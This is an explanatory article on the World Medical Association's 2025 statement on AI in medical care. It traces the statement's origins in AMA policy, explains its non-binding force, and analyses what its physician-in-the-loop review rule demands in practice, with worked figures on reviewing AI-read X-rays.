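# The World Medical Association's Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care

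## What is the statement, and does it bind anyone?

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) is a policy document on how doctors, hospitals, software companies and governments should handle artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. The World Medical Association (WMA) is an international federation of national medical associations. It wants AI to support a doctor's judgement rather than replace it, and calls AI with that purpose "augmented intelligence". To put this into practice, the statement's "physician-in-the-loop" rule requires a licensed physician to review an AI system's output, and keep the final say over it, before it affects a patient's care.

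The WMA cannot fine a hospital or strike off a doctor for ignoring the statement. The statement can bind someone only if another body has adopted it.

Delegates adopted the statement at the WMA's 76th General Assembly, held in Porto, Portugal, from 8 to 11 October 2025. It replaced a 2019 statement. Delegates from 54 national associations attended the Assembly, which adopted 21 policies in total (World Medical Association, 2025). The WMA announced the statement on 14 October in a press release, *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration* (World Medical Association, 2025). In it, Jack Resneck Jr., who chairs the WMA's Council, stated the central demand: "Physicians must stay in control of clinical decisions". The next General Assembly, held in Rotterdam in October 2026, left the AI statement unchanged. On 28 November 2026, the WMA's list of statements still included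 it with the Porto adoption date (World Medical Association, 2026).

### The kinds of AI it covers

AI in medicine is a loose label for several kinds of software, and the WMA's statement covers all of them, in research as well as in care. In image analysis, for example, a program trained on many thousands of past scans marks a spot on a mammogram that might be a tumour, and a radiologist then looks at the spot. Clinical decision support gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient. A hospital program might track the temperature, pulse and blood results of everyone on a ward and send an alert when one patient's results suggest the start of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Programs like these usually do one well-defined task, and the WMA's appendix calls them narrow AI.

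Generative AI produces new text or other content, often using a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. A doctor can have such a program listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record, or ask it for advice, such as which of two drugs suits a patient with kidney disease, and get a fluent paragraph back. The WMA's own examples are drafts of documentation and suggestions for treatment plans. These may be closer in risk than they seem, since the next doctor will read the note and act on it.

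For administrative tools, such as a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, the WMA asks for less, namely responsible use and "appropriate human oversight". But administrative software can also affect clinical care. An insurer's program that turns down a claim for a scan can leave the patient without the scan. The WMA seems to have seen this problem, because it wants patients to be able to dispute AI recommendations, including when insurers use AI in decisions on care, payment and coverage.

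### How the text is laid out

The statement opens with a preamble, some definitions and nine guiding principles, which include accountability, safe deployment and environmental impact. Eight sections follow, on physicians' roles and responsibilities, patient rights, governance and liability, clinical integration, data governance, medical education, research, and global collaboration. The WMA addresses the statement to physicians, other health professionals, healthcare organisations, developers, regulators, payers (insurers and others who fund care), academic institutions and industry. The main text ends with six groups of recommendations, for physicians and their associations, healthcare facilities, technology developers, regulators and policymakers, educational institutions, and researchers. These vary widely in length. Facilities get a full paragraph, which includes a request not to make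 the use of AI a condition of licensure or reimbursement, while researchers get one seven-word sentence. There are no recommendations for payers, though the WMA names them among its audiences. A short appendix defines technical terms.

### Who the WMA is and how it makes policy

Physicians from 27 countries founded the World Medical Association (WMA) in Paris on 17 September 1947. The WMA's *About us* page traces its purpose to the Second World War, after which doctors wanted an organisation that would protect their independence and hold the profession to high ethical standards. Its new president, Jung Yul Park, counted 117 constituent members and more than 10 million physicians in the inaugural speech that the WMA published in October 2026. People, even physicians, often mistake the WMA for the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency whose members are states, according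 to the WMA's *Council Member Orientation Guide* (2025).

This difference matters because the WMA's members are private bodies. Under its *Articles and Bylaws*, the World Medical Association (2023) admits only associations that no government controls, normally one per country. Each has one vote in the General Assembly for every 10,000 physicians, or part of 10,000, for whom it has paid dues, so an association that pays for 24,900 physicians has three votes.

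A policy has a long way to go before that vote. The World Medical Association (2024) sets out the route in its *Procedures and Operating Policies*, and the orientation guide fills in how it usually goes:

1. A national association, the individual doctors who belong as associate members, or one of the Council's standing committees proposes a text. A Review Committee checks its scope and format and looks for overlap with existing policy.
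2. The committee for medical ethics or the one for socio-medical affairs takes a first look. In most cases it recommends sending the draft to all member associations for written comments.
3. A single rapporteur, or a workgroup of at most six members, turns the draft and the comments into a compromise. The members of a workgroup should, where possible, come from different regions and hold different views on the issue.
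4. The committee debates the compromise. It can ask for another revision or another round of comments, and this often happens several times.
5. The Council, which is the WMA's governing body, amends the text, sends it back, rejects it or approves it. An approved text goes to the General Assembly for adoption.

A proposal normally needs a simple majority to pass in the Assembly. If the Council has classed it as a matter of medical ethics, three quarters of the delegates voting must support it.

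The procedure is designed to produce agreement among associations from very different health systems, which probably explains some of the wording, such as that patients should be able to refuse AI "where feasible" and learn about its role in their care "where possible". Every delegate must be a licensed physician, so nurses and software companies had no vote on the statement, although the WMA also addresses them. Their exclusion doesn't make it wrong to give physicians the last word over AI.

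The word "statement" has a fixed meaning at the WMA. A resolution is the WMA's reaction to a specific and usually urgent situation; in Porto, one called on the Israeli government to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Declarations and statements set out principles that the WMA expects to last and apply everywhere. Declarations are broad and statements are narrower, so there is a declaration on the rights of the patient and a statement on body searches of prisoners. The WMA's rules don't give either one more force than the other. They do ask for a review of every declaration and statement at least once every ten years. That is a long time in AI, and the WMA replaced its 2019 text after six years.

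### What force it has

None of the three is law, because a federation of private associations can't legislate. The WMA doesn't even oblige its own members to follow its policies. Apart from paying dues, a member association's general duties under the bylaws are to promote interest in the WMA's work, answer the Council's inquiries, and keep the Council informed about events at home. The WMA's disciplinary procedure starts with one member association's complaint about another and doesn't cover individual doctors.

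The WMA uses "must" throughout the AI statement. When it writes that physicians "must maintain appropriate AI literacy", it is describing what it sees as a professional duty, and any consequence for failing to meet that duty has to come from someone else.

The Declaration of Helsinki is the best example of how a non-binding WMA statement can become binding. The WMA first adopted it in 1964 as a set of ethical principles for medical research on human beings, and it isn't binding in international law either. *Normative framework of informed consent in clinical research* (Orzechowski et al., 2021) examined how 21 laws, regulations and professional codes from Germany, Poland and Russia relate to the Declaration. It found that the Declaration becomes binding in all three countries because their medical codes of ethics incorporate it.

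In Germany, WMA texts can become binding on doctors through the medical chambers. The national chamber, the Bundesärztekammer, writes a model code of conduct. The *(Muster-)Berufsordnung* (2026) opens with another WMA text, the Declaration of Geneva, as the physician's pledge, and it invokes the Declaration of Helsinki in its section on research. The model takes legal effect only when the assembly of a regional chamber adopts it as a statute and the supervising authority approves it. The Ärztekammer des Saarlandes, the chamber for one small German state, requires doctors who do research on human beings to observe the ethical principles of the Declaration of Helsinki, so a doctor there who disregards those principles breaks the chamber's rules.

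The Saarland clause names a particular version of the Declaration, the one from the WMA's 2008 assembly in Seoul, so a later revision doesn't enter the code until someone updates the reference. The WMA revised the Declaration again on 19 October 2024, as Thomas Gerst reported for the medical chamber of North Rhine. The Bundesärztekammer's overview of amendments (2026) includes the updated reference, and the German Medical Assembly passed the new model code in May 2026, about nineteen months after the WMA's revision. The regional chambers then have to adopt the change in their own codes.

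Legislators have also used the Declaration. The European Union's 2001 directive on clinical trials cited the 1996 version as reflecting the human rights on which such trials rest, according to the survey of research guidelines in *The concept of ‘vulnerability' in research ethics*. Courts, including the Supreme Court of Canada, have drawn on the Declaration too. *Chasing ‘vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* reports that it has also influenced scientific journals, through the conditions that publishers set for biomedical research.

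Even so, the Declaration hasn't made national rules uniform. Orzechowski and colleagues found that German and Polish rules involve a child who can understand a study in the decision to take part, while Russian rules involve only the child's legal representative. The rules differ even though the Declaration says no national norm should weaken its protections.

The AI statement could take the same routes as the Declaration of Helsinki, but Helsinki has had six decades, and research has natural checkpoints. A German doctor must ensure that an ethics committee has advised on a study before it begins, and a journal can reject the paper afterwards. A doctor who asks a chatbot a question between two appointments passes no such checkpoint. A professional code could still impose a duty, but the German model code, which the Medical Assembly revised seven months after Porto, has no section on AI. A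 court could also treat the statement as evidence of what a careful doctor does, without treating it as law.

The WMA also tries to work through licensing bodies. In its October 2026 statement on false health information, for example, it asks member associations to ensure that licensing boards have the authority to discipline health professionals who deliberately spread such information. The WMA can't give boards that authority itself, but it can ask a national association to press for it at home, where the association may have influence with a ministry.

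Lobbying of this kind may be the most realistic use of the AI statement in the short run. The WMA says it prefers the word "augmented" partly because this framing "enables more effective advocacy" with policymakers and regulators. It also says it has no large staff or public relations budget and depends on its members to promote its positions. Those members also write the positions. The American Medical Association's *AMA leadership and policy development through the World Medical Association* describes how the association's three presidents go to the WMA as a delegation to propose, debate and adopt policy. An association can thus propose an idea at the General Assembly and, if the vote goes its way, present it to its own government as the position of the world's doctors.

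## How did the WMA's position change between 2019 and 2025?

The WMA got the term "augmented intelligence" from the American Medical Association (AMA), which put it into its own policy in June 2018 and brought the WMA a draft statement in April 2019. The General Assembly adopted a statement with the term in its title that October. The WMA kept the term in 2025 but relies on it less. The 2019 statement mostly described AI as an aid and urged member associations to argue for keeping it that way. The 2025 statement sets a rule about who must check AI's output, gives patients a limited right to refuse the use of AI, and accepts that AI may do some tasks alone.

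### Where the term came from

Before 2018 the AMA had no policy on AI, and its board believed this put the association "at a strategic disadvantage" in the public debate. The board wrote a report to fill the gap, which the AMA later sent to the US government with its comments on the *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018). The report starts from a bill in Congress that distinguished between general and narrow AI. General AI would match a human across the whole range of thought, emotion and social behaviour, while narrow AI does one kind of job, such as recognising images. Three experts had told a House subcommittee in February 2018 that general AI was decades away. Doctors would therefore meet only narrow AI for the foreseeable future, and the board concluded that narrow AI is better called augmented intelligence.

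The board also quoted a technology company that preferred the term "augmented intelligence" because its systems enhance human expertise and don't try to copy all of human intelligence. The report's references show that the quote came from IBM's 2016 submission to the White House.

The last step of the board's argument is weak, because a program can be narrow and still do its one job without a doctor. This may have seemed a remote worry when the American Medical Association (AMA)'s *A Primer on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence* (2018) stated that the algorithms of the time made no autonomous decisions. But the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2019) discussed software that gives a definitive diagnosis by itself, and counted it as augmented intelligence too. Jack Resneck Jr., who now chairs the WMA's Council, presented that report as chair of the AMA's board.

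The AMA presented its draft statement for the WMA at a Council session in Santiago, Chile. According to the WMA's *World Medical Journal* (2019), the argument there for the word "augmented" was that AI would assist physicians, not replace them. The committee for socio-medical affairs made one amendment, calling for all healthcare AI to be transparent, reproducible and trusted by clinicians and patients, and sent the text on towards the Assembly.

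The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019) is clearly American in origin. Its definition of augmented intelligence is almost word for word the one in the American Medical Association (AMA) primer, and its only reference is a page on AI start-ups that the primer also cites. The AMA wrote in its 2019 report that "augmented" suits the purpose of these systems, "whether assistive or fully autonomous", because people intend them to coexist with human decision-making. The WMA gave the same reason in nearly the same words, but notably omitted the part about autonomous systems.

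### Does the word describe anything?

One objection is that "augmented" expresses a hope about how people will use software rather than a property of the software. Suppose two clinics use the same program to examine photographs of the retina and report whether patients with diabetes should see an eye specialist. In one clinic, a doctor also looks at every photograph, so the program augments the doctor. In the other, a nurse takes the photograph and books any referral based on the program's result alone.

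A footnote in the 2019 statement limits "health care AI" to systems that augment clinicians' work and don't replace it, so the claim that health care AI doesn't replace doctors is true by definition. The statement therefore doesn't cover systems that do replace doctors, although doctors might most want guidance on those.

One reply comes from the American Medical Association's 2019 report, which says the term is meant to state an "expectation" that technology should complement and extend human work. A system that fails to do so doesn't refute that expectation. Purpose also has legal consequences, since the report explains that a developer's legal duties in the United States depend on the software's intended use. It can shape design too. A program for use with a doctor needs a display that helps the doctor spot its mistakes, while a program that works alone has to detect when a photograph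 is too blurred to read.

This is a good defence of using "augmented" as a demand, but it gives weaker support to the WMA's 2019 claim that the word more accurately reflects what these systems are for, since some developers intend their software to decide alone.

Between 2019 and 2025, the WMA largely moved from describing AI in medical care to setting requirements for it. In the 2019 statement, "AI" means augmented intelligence from the second paragraph of the preamble onwards. In the 2025 statement, it means artificial intelligence, and augmented intelligence has a separate definition. That definition begins with the word "use", so the term now refers to something people do with the software. The physician-in-the-loop rule then turns the hope that AI will augment physicians' work into a requirement that a hospital can follow or break.

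The World Medical Association gives three reasons for keeping the word: it signals that the physician makes the final decision, it helps ensure that people design, test and regulate AI with the right ethical priorities, and it helps physicians' advocacy. A sceptic could take the last reason as an admission that the word protects doctors' territory, which the WMA does worry about. At the Santiago session its secretary general spoke of a growing trend to replace physicians with nurses and community health workers, and in Porto its outgoing president, Ashok Philip, said that healthcare teams need leaders and "those leaders must be doctors". The word could serve doctors' interests and still point to a rule that protects patients, but evidence would have to show whether the rule does protect them.

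### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2019 statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's role | AI augments a physician's care and doesn't replace it | A physician must review AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they shape care |
| AI working alone | No provision | Allowed in "specific, well-defined tasks", under human accountability |
| Generative AI | No mention | A definition, with draft notes and treatment plans as examples |
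| Learning after release | Explains locked and continuously learning systems | Asks for monitoring, because performance can drift |
| Patients | Confidentiality, and new models of consent for data | Also information about AI's role, refusal "where feasible", and a right to dispute recommendations |
| Insurers | No mention | The right to dispute covers insurers' use of AI |
| Data about clinicians | No mention | Clinicians must know and agree to the purpose; nobody may use the data to penalise them |
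| Doctors' skills | Training in what AI can and can't do | The same, plus upkeep of the skills to work without AI |
| Environment | No mention | Developers and users should weigh environmental impact alongside clinical value |
| Recommendations | For the WMA and its member associations | For doctors, facilities, developers, regulators, educators and researchers |

Three of the 2019 statement's four recommendations to member associations begin with the word "advocate". The body of the text contains some firm demands, such as that AI systems be transparent, but gives little guidance to a doctor who has received an AI recommendation about a patient. The 2025 statement tells doctors to review such recommendations and take responsibility for the decision. It also shifts some liability away from developers and those who mandate a system's use, where the 2019 statement had placed it.

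The short passage on independent tasks changes the WMA's view of AI more than anything else in the new text. In 2019 the WMA wrote only about systems that augment human intelligence. In 2025 it still says that AI supports human judgement, but makes an exception for tasks that AI may perform independently. It gives no examples of these tasks, so it is unclear how the physician-in-the-loop rule applies to them.

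The 2025 statement adds rules on clinicians' data, such as keystrokes, voice recordings and prescribing patterns, because software can monitor doctors as well as patients. Under the statement, a hospital may use this data to find out why a record system slows everyone down, if the doctors have agreed to it, but may not use it to set unrealistic quotas.

The World Medical Association's 2025 statement drops the 2019 distinction between "locked" systems and those that learn continuously, and asks for monitoring of AI systems in general. A locked system stops learning before doctors start using it, so a hospital that tests it in March has the same system in June. A continuously learning system changes its own model as new data arrive, and no human approves each change. It may adapt to local patients, but the AMA warned in its 2019 report that the system's rates of false alarms and missed cases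 may also change, in which case the March test is no longer good evidence of how it performs in June. Locked systems can also get worse, because the patients change while the software stays the same. Monitoring all systems is a sensible way to cover both risks, but the statement no longer prompts a hospital to ask which kind it is buying.

The 2025 statement may be weaker on privacy than the 2019 one. In 2019 the WMA warned that anonymising data doesn't protect patients enough, because a machine-learning algorithm can pick out one person in a large data set from as few as three data points. The 2025 statement doesn't repeat this warning. It requires patients' data to remain "anonymous and non-traceable" where AI is so deeply built into a health system that they can't refuse it. If the WMA was right in 2019, hospitals will struggle to guarantee such anonymity.

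The 2019 statement was inconsistent about bias. One paragraph claims that machine learning systems are designed to identify errors in data without perpetuating them. A later one warns that data sets normalise the errors and biases they contain, and that minorities may be disadvantaged because less data about them exists. The 2025 statement retains this concern and adds safeguards. Before a hospital uses an AI system, someone must assess how it might affect vulnerable and underrepresented groups. The hospital should then monitor the results for patients whom the training data covered poorly.

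Several of the additions had appeared in AMA policy two years earlier. In November 2023 the AMA issued principles covering generative AI, disclosure when AI directly affects care, and insurers' use of AI (*AMA issues principles for guiding AI development and use*, Medical Economics, 2023). It urged insurers not to let automated systems override clinical judgement or remove human review of individual cases. The overlap suggests that the AMA again supplied some of the ideas, although by 2023 the WMA would probably have known about generative AI without the AMA's help.

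### How the WMA wrote the 2025 text

The WMA's report of the Porto Assembly doesn't name a drafter, but it shows who in the WMA dealt with AI that year, and at which meetings. The Medical Technologies Working Group ran five public webinars from January to May 2025, hosted by Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association (AMA) and Jacob Mathew of the Kuwait Medical Association. Ehrenfeld had spoken for the AMA's first AI policy as a board member, in the association's *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*, and he was its president when it issued the 2023 principles.

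The World Medical Association (2025) printed the hosts' account of the webinars in the December issue of its journal. They present the series as education for doctors, with an invited expert at each session after the first:

- The first webinar explained machine learning, deep learning and large language models, and discussed the false statements that such models can produce.
- Barry Solaiman of Hamad Bin Khalifa University led the second, on law and ethics. It included the point that physicians often carry the liability even when technology plays a direct role in an error, an imbalance that can't last.
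- Michael Krauthammer of the University of Zurich covered current and future uses, from radiology to drug discovery, and the need for better validation and more representative data.
- Nathalie Bloch of Sheba Medical Center in Israel argued that developers should start from a real clinical problem, involve clinicians from the beginning, and test a tool in real clinics before wide use.
- Mary-Anne Hartley, who works on AI for humanitarian and low-resource settings, presented Meditron, an open-source medical language model. The discussion turned to who owns models and data, and to tools that can run on limited hardware.

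Much of this resembles the 2025 statement, which calls for shared liability, real-world validation, design with practising physicians, and support for locally developed tools. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, since the AMA, for example, had wanted practising physicians involved in design and validation since 2018.

Neil Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates Healthcare Information For All, a global network that works for access to reliable health information, noticed a gap in the first webinar. In *WMA Webinar*, Pakenham-Walsh (2025) quoted the WMA's summary, which says that AI's "primary function is to augment medical practice", and objected that it ignored how AI might change access to such information for health workers and the public. The statement the WMA adopted eight months later has no provision specifically for people who ask a chatbot their medical questions themselves.

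In Porto, the committee for socio-medical affairs passed the AI text on 9 October, the same day the Assembly held its scientific session on AI. The Assembly adopted the text without amendment two days later, so the session came too late to shape it much. The session is better evidence of what some leading members thought, and some of their ideas differed from the statement. Rui Nunes, a Portuguese bioethicist, called for a supranational system to regulate medical AI according to its risk to patients, while the statement calls only for international cooperation and for policies that align "as far as possible". Bernardo Duque Neves of the Portuguese Medical Association discussed responsibility shared between human and machine. The statement shares responsibility among people and organisations, and leaves the final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment with the physician. Ana Pina, from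 the same association, wanted teams with varied expertise to oversee AI collectively, whereas under the statement the physician consults the team and then decides.

None of these speakers is on record as opposing the statement, and the report of the Assembly mentions no dispute about AI. The World Medical Association describes a substantial debate on Gaza in the same report, so it didn't leave out every difficult subject. But the AI text appears there only in lists of policies. The journal's report on Santiago in 2019 was far more detailed, and even recorded the deletion of the word "voluntary" from a statement on salt. Associations may well have argued over the AI text in their written comments before it reached Porto.

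## What does the physician-in-the-loop rule require?

The rule, a single sentence in the 2025 statement's definitions, requires a licensed physician, "rather than any user", to review "all AI outputs before they shape clinical care" and keep final authority over them. The World Medical Association calls this an extension of the general "human-in-the-loop" principle, under which a person must approve a machine's output before anyone acts on it. Following the rule literally would take a great deal of doctors' time.

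### The wording

A licensed physician of any speciality can do the review. A dermatologist who checks an AI reading of a heart trace satisfies the wording, though a cardiologist would be a better choice. A patient can't do it, and neither can a nurse or a pharmacist, even if the software was designed for them.

The most demanding word in the rule is "all". The World Medical Association's press release accompanying the statement has a narrower version, which gives the physician ultimate authority over outputs "influencing diagnosis, treatment, or care decisions". It also omits the duty to review each output beforehand, which matters because a doctor can have authority over an output without having looked at it.

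It is also hard to say what counts as an output. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* describes software that checks every patient on a doctor's list each night for care gaps, such as an overdue test. If the doctor sees only the patients it flags, nobody reviews the decision not to flag the others. Yet that decision also affects care, because a patient who is wrongly passed over goes without the test.

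*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* requires a physician to sign off only on "clinically consequential decisions". Its example is an AI-drafted chemotherapy dose for a patient with failing kidneys, which looks plausible but may ignore a recent dose change or the trend in the patient's blood results. That dose would need a physician's signature under both this wording and the WMA's, but a nightly result of "nothing overdue" probably needs one only under the WMA's.

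A physician must review the output before it affects care. A doctor who corrects an AI-drafted note on Friday is too late if a colleague relied on it on Wednesday. Software that sorts a radiologist's worklist is a harder case, because it changes how long each patient waits, and does so before a doctor has looked at any of the scans.

Final authority means the physician can reject the AI's recommendations. The WMA wants hospitals to help doctors keep the skills to override AI and do essential tasks without it. It also wants a way to track AI recommendations against final decisions, which would show a hospital how often its doctors disagree with the software. If a doctor never disagrees, the software may be excellent, or the doctor may not be reviewing its recommendations properly.

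### Approving, supervising and auditing

If a hospital's AI writes reports on chest X-rays, the WMA's definition requires a radiologist to approve each report before it goes out. "Human oversight" is a broader term. It could also mean that the reports go out at once while a radiologist watches and steps in when something looks wrong, or that a radiologist checks a sample of last month's reports.

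*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the distinction from a taxonomy by Baum and Laux. A process with a human "in the loop" produces nothing without them, while a human "on the loop" can stop a process that runs by itself or change its results. The difference matters most when the radiologist is off sick, because reports wait under approval but go out unchecked under supervision. Either can hurt a patient, since a late report of a collapsed lung is dangerous too.

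Each arrangement also has its own weakness, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Approval is the strongest form of control but the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. Supervision becomes less reliable as the supervisor's attention fades. Reviewing only overall performance works for large numbers of decisions but is slow to reveal harm to an individual. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes, and keeping case-by-case approval for the most serious decisions and for vulnerable people.

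*Balancing Innovation and Control* makes a similar proposal for medicine. It says human oversight of every output is not always practical or necessary, and proposes oversight in proportion to the harm a patient could suffer, with a human in the loop for diagnosis, triage and treatment. The WMA says explainability should generally match the clinical risk and the system's autonomy, but it didn't apply that sliding scale to the physician's review.

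Some developers object to case-by-case approval. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coach between therapy sessions. If a clinician had to approve every reply, someone who wrote at midnight might wait until morning for an answer. The paper also argues that as AI becomes more accurate, the reviewer's job changes from making judgements to watching for rare errors, which people do badly. It proposes sending clinicians only the conversations most likely to need them. Anyone who runs such a service has a reason to prefer lighter review, and nobody may review a conversation that the filter fails to flag. But the concern about rare errors is serious, and it also applies to X-rays.

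A hospital can use more than one arrangement. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides a wrong output and corrects the report, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the errors, a committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. A radiologist who reads one film at a time may never notice that the software does worse on children, while someone who looks at the totals might. The WMA also asks for this kind of monitoring, but not as a replacement for the physician's review.

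### Can AI do anything alone?

The preamble's exception for independent tasks, "always under human accountability", seems to conflict with a rule that covers every output. There are at least four ways to reconcile the two passages, and they give different answers about an AI that reports some X-rays as normal:

- Independent tasks are administrative ones, where the WMA asks for less oversight. AI could send appointment reminders by itself, but it couldn't report an X-ray.
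- AI does the work alone, but a physician still reviews the result. The software could examine the X-ray and write the whole report without help, and a doctor would sign the report before anyone acted on it.
- A physician approves the task in advance. Doctors might decide that AI can report normal X-rays for adults under 40 with no history of cancer, much as a standing order lets a nurse give vaccines without asking about each patient. The AI would then work alone within those limits, and doctors would check samples.
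- The rule doesn't cover independent tasks at all. The WMA says its statement aims to cover uses of AI in medicine "where AI primarily augments human decision-making", and an AI that decides alone isn't augmenting anyone's decision. It could report normal X-rays as long as some person answered for the results.

Having a physician sign every report best fits the definition and also fits the "Accountability" principle that final responsibility for diagnosis must always lie with the physician. But if a physician approves everything, the WMA did not need to add that independent tasks remain under human accountability.

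Exempting independent tasks from the rule would explain that phrase, as well as the WMA's reference to the "degree of autonomy granted to the system" when it discusses explainability. Oddly, though, patients would then lose the rule's protection exactly where no doctor was involved. A sensible hospital might want advance approval, but the text is hard to read that way, since approving a task isn't the same as reviewing its outputs. Limiting independence to administrative tasks would avoid the conflict, but the preamble contains no such limit.

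A preamble normally explains a text's purpose and doesn't create exceptions to its rules, so a cautious hospital should assume that a physician has to sign. The WMA may have wanted to acknowledge that some independent systems already exist, without deciding what to do about them.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes a way for a system to move from full review to some independence. At first, people review everything the AI produces. Once there is convincing evidence that it is safe and stable, it may act directly in a few clearly defined cases, under continued supervision. Under the AMA's October 2026 framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, AI must also earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Becker's Hospital Review*. The WMA's statement doesn't specify what evidence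 a task needs before AI may do it alone, or who decides.

### What would reviewing every normal X-ray achieve?

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI reads 10,000 chest X-rays and marks 4,000 as normal. Read literally, the rule requires a physician to review all 4,000 before anyone tells those patients that they are clear. At two minutes each, the reviews take about 133 hours. If the AI missed a finding in two of the 4,000 X-rays, and review catches half of such misses, physicians would find one missed finding in those 133 hours.

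The answer depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often the reviewer notices. Let *e* be the share of "normal" X-rays with a missed finding, *c* the share of those misses that the reviewer catches, and *t* the minutes spent on each X-ray. Then:

hours of review per finding caught = *t* ÷ (60 × *e* × *c*)

The total number of X-rays drops out, so a larger hospital gets the same return on each hour. At two minutes per X-ray, the hours needed to catch one missed finding are:

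| Missed findings among the 4,000 | Reviewer catches 10% | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 667 hours | 133 hours | 74 hours |
| 20 | 67 hours | 13 hours | 7 hours |
| 80 | 17 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours |

With 80 misses, an alert doctor finds one every two hours, and few people would want to stop the review. With two misses and a doctor who catches a tenth of them, the hospital would have to review an average of five batches of 4,000 to find one. The miss rate and the catch rate probably aren't independent. If people are bad at watching for rare errors, then as the AI improves, there will be fewer misses to find and doctors will catch a smaller share of them. Only experiments with real doctors can measure the actual catch rate.

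Review has other drawbacks. If the doctor wrongly suspects a problem in one of every hundred normal X-rays, about 40 healthy people go for further tests. Doctors could instead use the same 133 hours to spend 80 more seconds on each of the 6,000 X-rays that the AI didn't mark as normal, where there is probably more to find. But the one finding might be an early lung cancer, and some hospitals would gladly pay for 133 hours of work to catch it.

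Dropping the review is hard to justify at first, because the hospital can't know that the AI misses only two findings in 4,000 unless somebody has checked. Later, checking a sample could partly replace the full review. Checking 400 of the 4,000 takes about 13 hours. If there are two misses, there is an 81% chance that the sample contains neither, so sampling does very little for those two patients. But if a new X-ray machine made the software less accurate and the misses rose to 80, the sample would contain about eight. A reviewer who catches half would find about four, which is enough to alert the hospital to a problem.

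The WMA doesn't define "review", so a doctor who spends only five seconds on each X-ray has arguably complied with the rule. At that pace, reviewing all 4,000 takes under six hours. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* points out that routine approval "supplies no oversight at all".

Doctors have some reason to hurry their review of AI outputs. In *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, one doctor compared AI readings of heart traces to laboratory results, which a physician has to verify, but another warned that the extra findings could add to doctors' workload. In its statement, the WMA asks that clinicians be spared "unnecessary cognitive load". A hospital that wants to do this and still have careful review will need more doctors or fewer AI outputs.

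### Why a physician?

One reason to require review by a physician, rather than by any qualified professional, is training. In his Porto speech, which the WMA (2025) printed in its journal, Ashok Philip argued that doctors must lead healthcare teams because no other healthcare professionals have the same "breadth and depth of training". An AI output often concerns one organ or one drug, and someone has to weigh it against everything else about the patient. For example, a lower dose of chemotherapy may spare the kidneys but let the tumour grow. The AMA's 2026 framework on the physician's role describes balancing such risks, in light of the patient's goals, as the physician's responsibility.

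Another reason is that one person should be answerable. If a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist can all approve an AI recommendation, each may assume that another has checked it. A regulator can also sanction a physician by taking away their licence.

The WMA takes the same view of human colleagues. In Porto it also revised its statement on scope of practice, task sharing and task shifting (2009, revised 2025), which covers the work each health profession may do. Under that policy, a physician should lead every multidisciplinary team, and diagnosis and prescribing must remain "the sole responsibility of the physician". The WMA warns that staff with less training who do physicians' work unsupervised may miss diagnoses, choose the wrong treatment and order more tests. It refers to studies in which such staff increased costs, but doesn't name any. In its press release, *World Medical Association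 Emphasizes the Importance of Physician Leadership in Health Care*, the WMA also raises fairness, arguing that poorer communities are often the ones left with care from non-physicians.

The scope-of-practice policy also mentions technology as a possible way to save money, since it can standardise some tasks and augment the skills of physicians and other professionals. The WMA evidently doesn't want AI to become a reason to hand doctors' work to cheaper staff. The AMA has a similar policy. AI tools that diagnose or prescribe must work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

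The difficulty is that other professions already make clinical decisions under their own licences. In the United Kingdom, nurses and pharmacists with an extra qualification can prescribe. When software warns a hospital pharmacist that two drugs interact, the pharmacist may well understand the warning better than the doctor who prescribed them. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* therefore lets pharmacists, physicians and other health professionals accept, change or reject the AI's advice on medication. Under the WMA's rule, a physician would have to review the warning before the pharmacist acted on it. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert at night would have to find a doctor before changing the patient's care in response, even though the alert is meant to save time.

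Under the WMA's definition, the physician keeps ultimate clinical responsibility, but all relevant licensed professionals should be "adequately consulted". This suits a team on a ward round, where the pharmacist can object to a dose and the doctor then decides. It is less useful in a clinic that nurses run alone. The WMA wants AI to narrow gaps in access to care, including in places with few resources, but those gaps often exist partly because there are too few physicians.

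The argument about training is the only one for the rule that favours physicians in particular. Nurses and pharmacists can also lose their licences, and a hospital can make a pharmacist the one person responsible for drug warnings. How much training favours the physician depends on the task.

The argument from training could also undermine the rule, because if authority should go to whoever is most skilled, that might eventually be AI. In August 2026 an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* argued that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at providing care, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that he doesn't think simply performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. His reply is about what medicine is, so better test scores for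 AI wouldn't refute it.

The WMA has itself endorsed a broader rule when speaking with other professions. It belongs to the World Health Professions Alliance (WHPA), which also represents dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists. In WHPA's *WHA79 Individual Statement* (2026), which the alliance delivered to the World Health Assembly in May, the WMA and its partners asked for rules under which "licensed health professionals retain final clinical authority". WHPA's *EB158 Individual Statement*, which the WMA delivered to the Executive Board of the World Health Organization, makes the same request and cites the WMA's AI policy in support of its position. (The alliance dates it to February 2025, eight months before the WMA adopted that policy, so the year is probably a mistake.)

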